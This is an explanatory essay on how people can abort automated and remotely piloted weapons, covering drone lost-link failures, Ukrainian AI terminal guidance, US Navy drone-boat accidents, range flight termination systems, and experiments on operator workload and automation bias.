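The best response to a lost link also depends on where the craft is, and friendly forces can break a link by accident. In September 2020 an American crew in Kuwait tried to launch an MQ-9 Reaper, a larger successor to the Predator, while another Reaper was rolling down the runway after landing. Both were on the same frequency, and the landing aircraft lost its link, turned left and ran off the runway, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* (2021). Its lost-link procedure started while it was still on the ground, where a routine meant for flight is of little use.

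### Calling off a loitering munition

Loitering munitions are better suited to a remote stop than most weapons because they are slow and many send back video until they hit. The operator of a tube-launched Switchblade 300 can break off an attack, send the munition back to circling, and then choose another target or crash it somewhere harmless. Its maker, AeroVironment, calls this a "wave-off". US troops in Afghanistan reportedly waved off more than a dozen Switchblades to avoid civilian casualties. This is one of very few counts of successful aborts for any automated weapon, but it does not include attacks that should have been aborted and were not.

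The Israeli-made Harpy needs no link to its crew. Before launch, the crew programs a search area and the kinds of radar to look for. Harpy then flies to the area, circles, and dives onto a matching radar signal without anyone approving the target. If it finds nothing before its flight ends, it destroys itself. A radar crew may escape by switching off its transmitter, so it can have a better chance of stopping a Harpy than the crew that launched it.

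Harpy homes in on radar signals, which keeps it away from most civilians, but it would endanger a friendly radar that began transmitting inside the search area. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, later built the related Harop with a camera and a data link, so that an operator can choose the target and abort the attack. An enemy could jam that link, however.

### Drones that guide themselves in Ukraine

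Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone toward a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the target's image and steers the drone toward it, even if the pilot loses contact with the drone. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports that Ukraine had introduced dozens of these systems by November 2025 and that some were in thousands of drones. Russia also uses the technology.

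AI guidance has since spread to larger aircraft. The website Trench Art reports that Ukraine put it on short-range drones on a large scale in 2025, and on fixed-wing drones that strike farther behind the front in 2026. In June 2026, pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last part of the flight, according to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine.

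The self-guided phase can last from several seconds to a couple of minutes. TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, guides the drone over the final 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. At 25 metres per second, that takes 16 to 20 seconds. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that he could place his marker 2 to 3 km from a car. At the same speed, the self-guided flight would take up to two minutes, which may give the pilot time to notice a mistake.

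A pilot can stop a drone's attack only while the command link works. On Litavr, a Ukrainian drone that attacks other drones, the pilot presses a button to hand the steering to the drone's software, from as far as 2 km away in good weather. The pilot can still control the engine and detonate the drone remotely. But if jamming blocks the command signal, the drone can stop only if its own software abandons the attack, for example because it has lost sight of the target.

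Mex's account also shows that the software affects what the drone hits. It is trained to recognise objects such as cars and motorcycles, and if he places his marker roughly, it adjusts to the vehicle. This helps a pilot whose picture is breaking up, but it also means that the last human choice may be approximate. If two vehicles are close together, the software could select the wrong one just as the pilot loses the ability to correct it.

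There is good evidence that these drones keep flying toward a target after losing contact with their pilot. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. The drone locked onto its target and kept flying after the signal failed. Mex said his unit could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 km away without such guidance.

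Claims about how well the drones perform are much weaker. Litnarovych repeats a company release in which The Fourth Law says its module vastly improves strike rates. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which draws on reporting by Le Monde, reports that front-line soldiers were sceptical at first but that one unit ordered a batch after a demonstration. The order shows that the unit thought the module worth trying, which is better evidence than a press release but much weaker than a measured hit rate. People in the industry told Pavlov and Hunder that the software often still needs improvement and that battlefield conditions affect its performance. Neither army publishes how often a locked drone hits the wrong object, which is the figure that matters most for unintended engagements.

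Fibre-optic drones are another answer to jamming, and they keep the pilot in control. Each drone unspools a thin cable behind it, so it has no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that their share of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard rose from about a fifth to 70%. The National Guard presumably wanted drones that get through, but these also let the pilot call off an attack until moments before impact, unless the cable breaks. Jamming therefore does not push every army toward weapons that nobody can stop.

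Russia has used satellites to keep its drone links working at longer range. It began fitting Starlink terminals to drones in large numbers around January 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. The company that runs the satellites can cut a drone's connection, but whether this stops an attack or only ends the pilot's control depends on how the drone responds to losing its link.

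### Reports of drones that chose their own targets

Terminal guidance begins after a person has picked a target, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) examines a claim that drones picked their own. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in about mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without any person approving the attacks. This "Terminator mode", as the report calls it, would have made an abort impossible by design, even without jamming.

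Ukraine has not confirmed the test. It says a person must make any decision to strike, which is compatible with terminal guidance but not with Kokhanovskyy's account. The claim comes from someone in the drone business, who may have a commercial interest in it, so it deserves caution until logs, video or a second witness support it.

Gerald Mako warns in the Small Wars Journal article that drones without a link may leave few operator logs or video recordings, which makes illegal attacks harder to prove and easier to deny. Wreckage can provide some of the missing evidence. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module and readable object-recognition software in a Russian drone that had killed three people (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*).

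But recognition software in a drone does not prove that the drone chose its own target, because drones with terminal guidance carry similar software. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian developers describe their Tyuvik attack drone as striking autonomously after an operator has determined the target. To tell the two cases apart, investigators would need a record of whether a pilot marked the target before impact.

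### When unmanned aircraft lose contact

Some lost-link routines have worked as designed. In February 2009 an electrical failure cut all communications with a Predator near Balad air base in Iraq. The aircraft shut down its engine and put itself into a spin it could not recover from, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009). The crash destroyed the drone, worth about $4.5 million, and hurt nobody, but the same routine could have killed people over a city.

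The routine for returning to base after lost contact failed on an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, on 2 August 2010. Operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact about 75 minutes into a test flight, FlightGlobal (2010) reports. Instead of returning, the helicopter flew about 23 miles (37 km) the wrong way, into restricted airspace near Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* cites a Navy spokesman who put it about 40 miles from the capital. The operators switched to another ground control station, regained control and landed it.

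The cause was a flaw in the software's logic. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and the software dropped the routine, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). The Navy restricted flights and wrote a software correction. A test that only cut the link and waited would not have exposed this fault. Testers also need to make the link drop in and out, since jamming seldom cuts it off all at once.

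If both the link and the fail-safe fail, the only option left is to destroy the craft from outside. On 13 September 2009, controllers lost control of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and it held a course that would have taken it out of the country. A piloted American aircraft shot it down in a remote northern area, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. There were no reports of civilian injuries.

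Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds details from leaked Pentagon documents. The Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan, and its controllers had repeatedly tried to regain control. An F-15E fighter hit the drone's engine with a Sidewinder missile. A controller then recovered the link at the last minute and steered the drone into a mountainside.

The shootdown worked because the Reaper was flying steadily through airspace that the United States controlled, with a fighter close enough to catch it. An army could not shoot down thousands of small drones this way when each is a few seconds from its target.

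Russia apparently faced a similar problem on 5 October 2024 with an S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth combat drone that weighs more than 20 tonnes. Video from near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine shows one aircraft shooting down another. The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that the attacker appeared to be a Russian Su-57 fighter, though Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, could not confirm the aircraft type from the video. According to the BBC, analysts believed that Russia had lost control of the drone, perhaps because of Ukrainian jamming, and destroyed it to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. Neither government had commented officially when the BBC reported this.

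The loss of control is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. A Ukrainian aviation expert told the BBC that the fighter may have been relaying the drone's control signal. If so, even an aircraft flying nearby could not restore control. Destroying the drone achieved only part of its presumed purpose, because Ukrainian investigators quickly reached the wreckage. Shooting down a stray drone also puts the people underneath it in danger. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* mentions photographs of the remains on a house that had caught fire, although this first-day report described the aircraft as a fighter shot down by Ukraine.

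### The US Navy's robot-boat trials

A drone boat stays afloat when its engine idles, but stopping it is not always safe. In May 2025, the US Navy tried to launch about 30 drone boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. They became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, finishing at 9 a.m.

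Idling was far safer than having 30 boats ignore orders and keep moving, but it left the crews with no quick way to clear the water. In combat, the idle boats would also have been easy to capture or sink.

The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Four sailors were less satisfied with how it went, and the Navy's follow-up report included a complaint that company representatives had misguided the military. According to Chomsky, Anduril responded to the wider criticism by saying that several boats had needed towing because of a software fault, apparently in the same trial. The company says it fixed the fault before testing resumed, that such exercises are the right place for problems to surface, and that "we do fail … a lot" in thousands of tests a year. This response does not address the complaint about what its representatives told the Navy, though it is reasonable to want faults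 to appear in trials and not in battle.

In June a different failure nearly killed a boat captain near Port Hueneme, California. Katrina Manson describes it in her book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support boats were towing drone boats out to sea with their autonomy switched off. One drone, which ran software from the defence contractor L3Harris, entered autonomous mode and sped away while still tied to its towboat.

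To prevent collisions, the software required the drone to keep 80 metres from all other objects. The rope held the drone presumably much closer than that to the towboat, so the rule helped to cause the accident. The drone swerved until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The drone then turned and sped toward the captain. A second towboat moved between them, and a third picked up the captain about three minutes after the drone first moved.

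An operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the drone's safety lock. The towboat's captain, who was the person in danger, could not take control of the drone. The boats now have a physical button that blocks such accidental commands and a clearer display of their operating mode. These changes should prevent a repeat, but they would not obviously help a towboat crew stop a drone that was already moving. L3Harris said that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had proved able to control a mix of unmanned craft.

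In July two drone boats collided off California, according to Jeans, a Reuters reporter. One stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, the other hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats' makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment, as did the Navy. This time the hazard seen in the May trial caused an accident. An idling boat is safe only if everything around it, including other robot boats, can detect and avoid it.

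A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that the June and July accidents both involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and other companies' autonomy software. A stop order has to pass between the same systems. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, later paused an L3Harris contract worth almost $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

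### Flight termination systems on test ranges

The most carefully engineered remote stops are the flight termination systems used on test ranges, where a stray missile could hit a town. These systems end the flight of a missile or drone on command or automatically. They may cut the engine, break open the motor or force the control surfaces into a position that makes the craft fall. The Range Commanders Council, which represents US test ranges, issued its current standard for these systems in June 2025.

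The standard requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence. In other words, engineers should be 95% sure that the system would work at least 999 times in 1,000. To show this by testing alone, they would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The council considers the requirement met if designers follow its rules for design, component testing and checks before flight, so nobody has to run 3,000 tests of each system. The success rate is therefore a prediction backed by strict engineering rather than a measurement.

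The design rules deal with many of the failures seen in drones and robot boats. No single fault may disable the termination system, which generally means duplicate parts with separate batteries and cables. A failure elsewhere in the craft must not prevent termination. If a remotely piloted craft has an autopilot, its termination link must be independent of the ordinary control link and take priority over it, with the control link as a backup. If the craft has no autopilot, losing the control link must make it fall within an area the range has cleared. The council also warns designers about faults that could stop a receiver from detecting the loss of a valid signal.

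Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the physical action. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers 225 metres in that time, but 2.7 km in the three seconds that a safety officer might take to react. The council tells ranges to count the whole delay, including tracking, displays, human reaction and transmission. If the total is too long, the range may have to restrict the flight path. This rule ties the speed of the stop to where the weapon can do harm, which Directive 3000.09 does not do.

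Range safety staff control the termination console, and the team testing the weapon needs their approval to activate the system. The person who decides to end a flight is therefore outside the team that wants it to succeed. Their decision is also simpler than a soldier's. They have to judge whether the craft could reach a protected area, and tracking equipment can help, whereas a drone pilot has to judge whether the vehicle on the screen is really the enemy.

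Many missiles carry a termination system only during tests. In combat, its receivers, batteries and explosives would add weight that designers would rather use for fuel or a warhead, and they would be hard to justify on a drone whose whole guidance module costs $100. A weapon deep in enemy territory may also be out of range of any friendly transmitter. And because termination cannot be undone, an enemy who copied the command could destroy every weapon that accepted it. Encryption reduces that risk but requires troops to load the right keys. In 2003, the Patriot crew had no codes loaded for one of its identification modes.

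None of these reasons applies strongly to a harbour trial. If someone on the towboat had held a separate radio-operated engine cut-off, they might have ended the June accident within seconds. Designers could also cheaply apply some of the principles, such as an independent stop circuit, to combat weapons.

### Missions that leave no report

Public records of unmanned craft consist mostly of crashes, near disasters and leaks. The Register notes that unmanned aircraft routinely lose their links and that operators almost always regain control soon afterwards. These events seldom become news. Three known failures of a lost-link routine would mean a failure rate of 3% if there were 100 lost links, but 0.003% if there were 100,000.

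Flight hours are a poor substitute for that number. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours before its routine failed, but those hours are weak evidence that the routine works unless the link had often broken during them. Anduril's spokesperson also cited flight hours in defending Altius, a drone that crashed in tests, telling Reuters that the failures were isolated examples among hundreds of tests and that Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. Reuters could not determine how many of the drone's test flights had failed. Counting boats would overstate the failures in the May trial, because 30 boats that stop for the same software fault amount to one independent failure.

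Investigators may not be able to explain why a drone lost its link. A Predator disappeared in September 2017 after its satellite link failed, and officials lacked the evidence to determine why, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*.

Crash reports probably make lost-link routines look worse than they are, while missing reports may make the self-guided drones in Ukraine look better than they are. A pilot who loses the video before impact may never learn what the drone hit, and a mistaken strike leaves no wreck for the drone's owner to inspect. Russia and Ukraine together build several million drones a year, so even a low rate of mistakes could mean many unrecorded deaths.

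A useful record would list every lost link, along with whether a person had already chosen a target and whether the craft then did what its designers intended. It would also give the number of stop orders operators sent and the number that took effect before impact. Most unmanned craft already log some of this information. The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate's draft defence bill could collect it, if the repository also covered missions on which nothing went wrong.

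## Experiments on operators who supervise weapons

Mission records seldom show how often supervisors miss a machine's mistake, but in an experiment researchers can plant mistakes and count how many the participants catch. The veto formula uses the chance that an operator stops a mistaken engagement (s) and the chance that the operator stops a correct one (f). Experiments have measured quantities close to both, but mostly with volunteers or simulators and in much calmer conditions than combat.

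### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest swarm that researchers have used to measure one person's workload was part of OFFSET, a programme on robots in cities that was run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. At the last field exercise, in November 2021, a commander in a virtual-reality headset directed up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated vehicles.

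Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from signs such as heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Over 12 shifts, it classified 3.2% of its 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

That result comes from two commanders who had helped to develop the system and had spent four years on the project. The headset could not track their eyes, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model, although looking is probably what matters most for spotting a wrong target. Other staff watched for safety in the field and changed batteries. The robots carried no weapons. Printed tags stood for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the robots dealt with some of them by short-range radio. The 3.2% measures how often the commanders were overloaded and does not show how many wrong engagements they would have caught.

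According to Oregon State University, the commanders chose "plays", much as a quarterback does, rather than driving each robot. Software could pick the robots to carry out a play. A command that halts a whole play works as well on a hundred robots as on ten, but checking whether each robot has the right target means looking at each one separately. A person who can stop a swarm may therefore still be unable to supervise its individual attacks.

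### Redirecting missiles in flight

An older experiment used a task closer to a real abort. The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile can accept a new target in flight, which spares the original one. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, had 42 Navy participants monitor simulated missiles on two screens and redirect them when the situation changed. Participants also answered questions by chat, and their response times measured how much attention they had to spare. With more missiles to control, they had less spare attention and performed worse.

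Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain later put the limit at 12 missiles, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, a 2007 review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues. However, the simulation notified participants when a missile needed a new target. A supervisor may get no such notice when a weapon picks the wrong target, so the limit for supervisors who must catch that error is probably lower than 12.

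The researchers repeatedly told participants that chat was their least important task, but many answered every chat question before turning to an urgent missile. Those still replying ten seconds after a retargeting notice tended to score lower overall, though the correlation was only about −0.29 and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory. In another experiment, a faster flow of chat messages affected some tasks even when the messages were irrelevant to the reader. An order to cease fire should therefore have its own signal, because operators may otherwise answer routine questions first.

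Other simulations produced lower limits. In the 2007 review, people who had some help with navigation and approved the machines' decisions could handle four or five vehicles. The number rose to between 8 and 12 when the automation did more of the navigation or acted unless someone vetoed it. In most of these studies, experts judged whether performance was acceptable. A model that also accounted for delays and missed targets predicted that performance would be best with two to four armed drones and would suffer beyond about five.

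### How spare attention limits the number of weapons

Researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can control "fan-out". A simple version is:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can run alone ÷ time it then needs from the operator) + 1

If a weapon can run alone for 285 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the formula gives 20 weapons per operator, which leaves the operator no idle time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* also counts the time vehicles spend waiting for a person, which cut predicted capacity by up to 67%. Vehicles waited mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. Waiting cut capacity by 36% even in a highly automated system in which vehicles acted unless the operator objected.

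Waiting matters even more for a veto because a wrong engagement has a deadline. Suppose each weapon needs a 15-second check once every five minutes on average, at random times, and the operator finishes every check in the order it arises. Queueing theory then gives:

average wait = (share of time busy × length of a check) ÷ (2 × share of time free)

| Weapons | Share of time busy | Average wait before a check starts | Checks finished within 20 seconds |
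|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 2 seconds | 86% |
| 8 | 40% | 5 seconds | 69% |
| 12 | 60% | 11 seconds | 49% |
| 16 | 80% | 30 seconds | 26% |

With 16 weapons, the operator is free a fifth of the time and may not look overloaded, but finishes only about a quarter of the checks within 20 seconds. The operator can't deal with the wrong engagement first, because finding out which one is wrong requires a check.

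A late check stops neither a mistaken engagement nor a correct one, so s and f fall together. In the earlier illustration, an operator who was always free stopped 50 mistaken engagements and 198 correct ones out of 10,000. With 16 weapons and a 20-second window, the same operator would stop about 13 mistaken engagements and 52 correct ones. The veto would still be worthwhile at the same ratio of harms, but its net benefit would be only about a quarter as large. The benefit would be smaller still if hurried operators also judge less well.

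### Long watches with little to do

Too little work also makes people miss things. In the 1940s the British armed forces wanted to know how long a radar operator could keep an effective watch. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for rare signals miss more of them after about half an hour.

In a more recent simulation, people supervised a network of unmanned vehicles through a long mission in which little happened, and their attention declined over the hours. The best performers stayed focused through extreme concentration or by switching their attention in ways that kept them engaged. Participants who played video games did worse at destroying hostile targets. The boredom was realistic and close to what Hawley's general described among Patriot crews. But looking away from a simulation endangers nobody, so trained crews in a war zone may stay alert for longer.

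Mistakes are also much rarer in service than in most experiments. If 1% of engagements are mistaken, an operator who sees ten engagements in a deployment has a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. To an operator who sees none, the machine will seem always right.

### Whether people follow a wrong classification

The newest experiment on this question, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. (Kahn also co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and Aegis crews.) The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which the researchers made right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer.

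The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

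The paper suggests that West Point's training explains the difference between the groups but says it cannot prove this. The groups also differed in skill. In untimed practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

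Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. If operators overruled a correct machine that often, a veto would stop nearly half of all correct engagements, but the 44.4% probably overstates the problem. It seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed on the right answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin count people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the cadets' figure covers 516 rounds, close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524).

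Neither percentage can be used directly in the veto formula, because the published totals include cases in which the operator had to decide whether to call an aircraft friendly. The formula needs only the cases in which the question was whether an aircraft was hostile. In those cases, an operator fails to stop a wrong engagement by accepting that a friendly aircraft is hostile, and stops a right one by rejecting a correct warning.

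The cadets also had to form their own opinion before they received the machine's advice. A crew supervising an automatic weapon often sees the computer's label first, as the Patriot crew did when its screen labeled an object over Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. A veto usually fails because people do not act when nothing prompts them, but the experiment tested only whether they acted on wrong advice.

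### Who relies on the machine, and when

The 2022 test was part of a survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used the survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. Their chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the overconfidence of people who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. The differences are modest, and a change of answer could be right or wrong.

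Skill at the task made a similar difference. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. Teaching air defence crews to recognise jets on radar may therefore help as much as teaching them how AI works.

These volunteers had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments from other fields and finds that nine showed automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. The evidence of bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Surveys of the public may therefore exaggerate how readily trained crews accept a wrong label. But expertise helps only if crews have other information to check the label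 against, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had little.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists who work with AI, cites one experiment in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. Hurried people might accept the machine's answer without checking it, or ignore it because reading it takes time. A weapon that fires unless the operator vetoes it would fire in either case, while a weapon that needs approval would fire in the first case but might not in the second.

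A more accurate machine can also make its supervisor less careful. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut a weapon's rate of mistakes from 1% to 0.5%, and its more trusting operator now catches 30% of them instead of 50%. Out of 10,000 engagements, 35 mistakes get through, down from 50. But if the operator still stops 2% of correct engagements, the veto now prevents 15 mistakes instead of 50 while blocking about 200 correct engagements, as before. It therefore helps only if a mistake does more than 13 times as much harm as stopping a correct engagement, up from about four times.

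### The Vincennes and the Navy's decision displays

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off and flew toward it. The crew had a few minutes to identify the aircraft. They mistook the climbing airliner for a descending fighter and shot it down. The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which studied how officers in a ship's combat information centre make such decisions and what their screens should show them.

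The researchers first tested experienced officers on their existing equipment, in crowded coastal scenarios with contacts whose nationality and intentions were unclear. Despite their experience, the officers periodically lost track of the situation. The researchers then built a prototype display that plotted a contact's movements over time, so that officers could see when it was climbing, and listed the evidence for and against it being a threat.

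Eight expert Navy teams worked through scenarios with their usual system alone or with the prototype added. With the prototype, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early in the scenario and needed fewer messages to clarify the situation. They also took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

The experiment tested real crews doing their own job, so it was closer to combat than the swarm trials or the aircraft pictures. But the increase in defensive action is mainly evidence that the display helped ships protect themselves. Showing that it would also protect an airliner would require counting how often teams fired on harmless contacts with and without it. The crews also needed fewer messages, which helps more directly with stopping an attack because it leaves the radio and the crew's attention free for someone who has noticed a mistake.

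### Five designs for catching a mistake

Designers can help a supervisor in several ways, which act on different steps of the stopping sequence:

| Design | What experiments found | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Show how reliable the machine is | Cadets relied more on a source that they thought well tested | The machine can be confident and wrong |
| Show the reason for a classification | Navy teams identified critical contacts sooner with a display that included this | A simplistic or difficult explanation can increase misplaced trust |
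| Sound an alarm | Alerts halved damage in a drone simulation | Crews may learn to ignore false alarms |
| Require confirmation | Results conflict | Approval can become automatic |
| Provide a single stop control | None of these experiments isolated its effect | It does not help anyone to notice a mistake |

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. Matched members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. The paper interprets the cadets' response as well-judged trust. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description did not indicate which advice to believe. A confidence display on a real weapon would be more informative on average, but it might not have saved the Tornado, whose track met all of the computer's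 criteria for a missile.

Showing operators the underlying evidence seems more promising, if they can check it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to question the machine's output and verify it independently. A plot of height against time lets the operator check whether an aircraft is climbing, whereas a statement that the target "matches a missile profile" mostly repeats the machine's classification.

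Alarms can alert operators to problems they have overlooked. *Dynamic Operator Overload* describes a system that tracked people's eye movements as they guided simulated drones around hazards and warned them when it predicted they were about to miss one. The damage fell by half. However, the computer already had the hazards' locations. A weapon that has misidentified a jet as a missile does not detect the error, so an alarm would need an independent source, such as the flight schedule or a second radar.

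False alarms limit how much such a system can help when mistakes are rare. Suppose an alarm sounds for 80% of mistaken engagements and 5% of correct ones, and 1% of engagements are mistaken. Out of 10,000 engagements, it would sound correctly 80 times and falsely 495 times, so 14% of alarms would be right. A crew that stopped firing whenever the alarm sounded would fail to engage many real threats, and a crew that had learned to ignore alarms would gain nothing from them. An alarm that showed the contradictory data and let the operator judge would be better.

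Experimental results differ most on whether an operator should approve each action or only veto it. In tests by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones, which the 2007 review describes, approval gave the best performance, the best awareness of the situation and the most trust. But Cummings and Mitchell found that veto control could improve performance when people had to schedule the tasks of several drones, and that approval worked poorly under a heavy workload. These results are compatible if approval works well with a few vehicles but causes delays with many. Scheduling also differs from deciding whom to attack, because a late approval spoils a schedule, while a delay in firing a weapon may save a friendly aircraft.

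Operators can approve a shot without checking it. In a simulation of armed drones by Dunlap and colleagues, operators "had become attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and the drones killed more non-targets under higher levels of automation. Requiring operators to pick out a piece of evidence before approving a shot would make them less likely to approve by habit, but it would also slow their response to every real missile.

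With a single stop control, operators would not have to choose quickly between hold fire, cease fire and engage hold. That should let them give the order faster and prevent some wrong orders. Researchers could test this by timing crews who already know that a target is friendly, with one button and with the present commands. A crew under attack might hesitate to use a control that stops everything. A button that stops only the engagement of the selected target would avoid that problem, provided the operator had selected the right track.

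### Consequences for crews, training and veto windows

The number of weapons one person can supervise depends on how many checks may arise at once and how long each one takes, so the experiments don't support a fixed number. In a saturation attack, if a hundred drones dive at their targets within the same minute, one operator can check only a few. Commanders could add operators, spread the attacks out, or let one person approve a group of targets that are clearly alike, such as tanks in an open field.

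In the earlier illustration with 12 weapons, a single operator is free to start a check at once only 40% of the time. If two operators share the same 12 weapons and either can stop any of them, at least one operator is free more than 80% of the time. This advantage disappears if each operator can control only half of the weapons and both halves become busy at the same time.

Instructors could insert wrong classifications into training without warning, so that crews experience mistakes they might never meet on duty. Lyell and Coiera's finding about varied accuracy suggests that this could also keep crews more alert. The drills should include correct classifications that look suspicious, or crews may learn to pass by stopping everything. Instructors also need to pool many results before judging a method, because chance has a large effect on short tests. If each test contains ten mistakes, an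 operator who catches half of all mistakes on average will catch anywhere from three to seven in about 90% of tests. Training also needs care because the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found suggests that a short introduction to AI might move soldiers from wariness to overconfidence.

A veto window has to be long enough to cover the wait for an operator's attention. Under the assumptions behind the table of waiting times, an operator supervising 4 weapons needs a window of about 24 seconds to finish nine checks out of ten. With 8 weapons the window is about 30 seconds, and with 12 it is about 47. Sending the order and stopping the weapon take more time. In the aircraft test, by comparison, people had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a single picture, with nothing else to watch.

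Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that Patriot operators in 2003 had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision, whereas the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The first figure may be the computer's countdown, and the second the whole time from detection to launch. Fifteen seconds would allow one 15-second check only if the operator was already looking at the right track and the order took no time to send.
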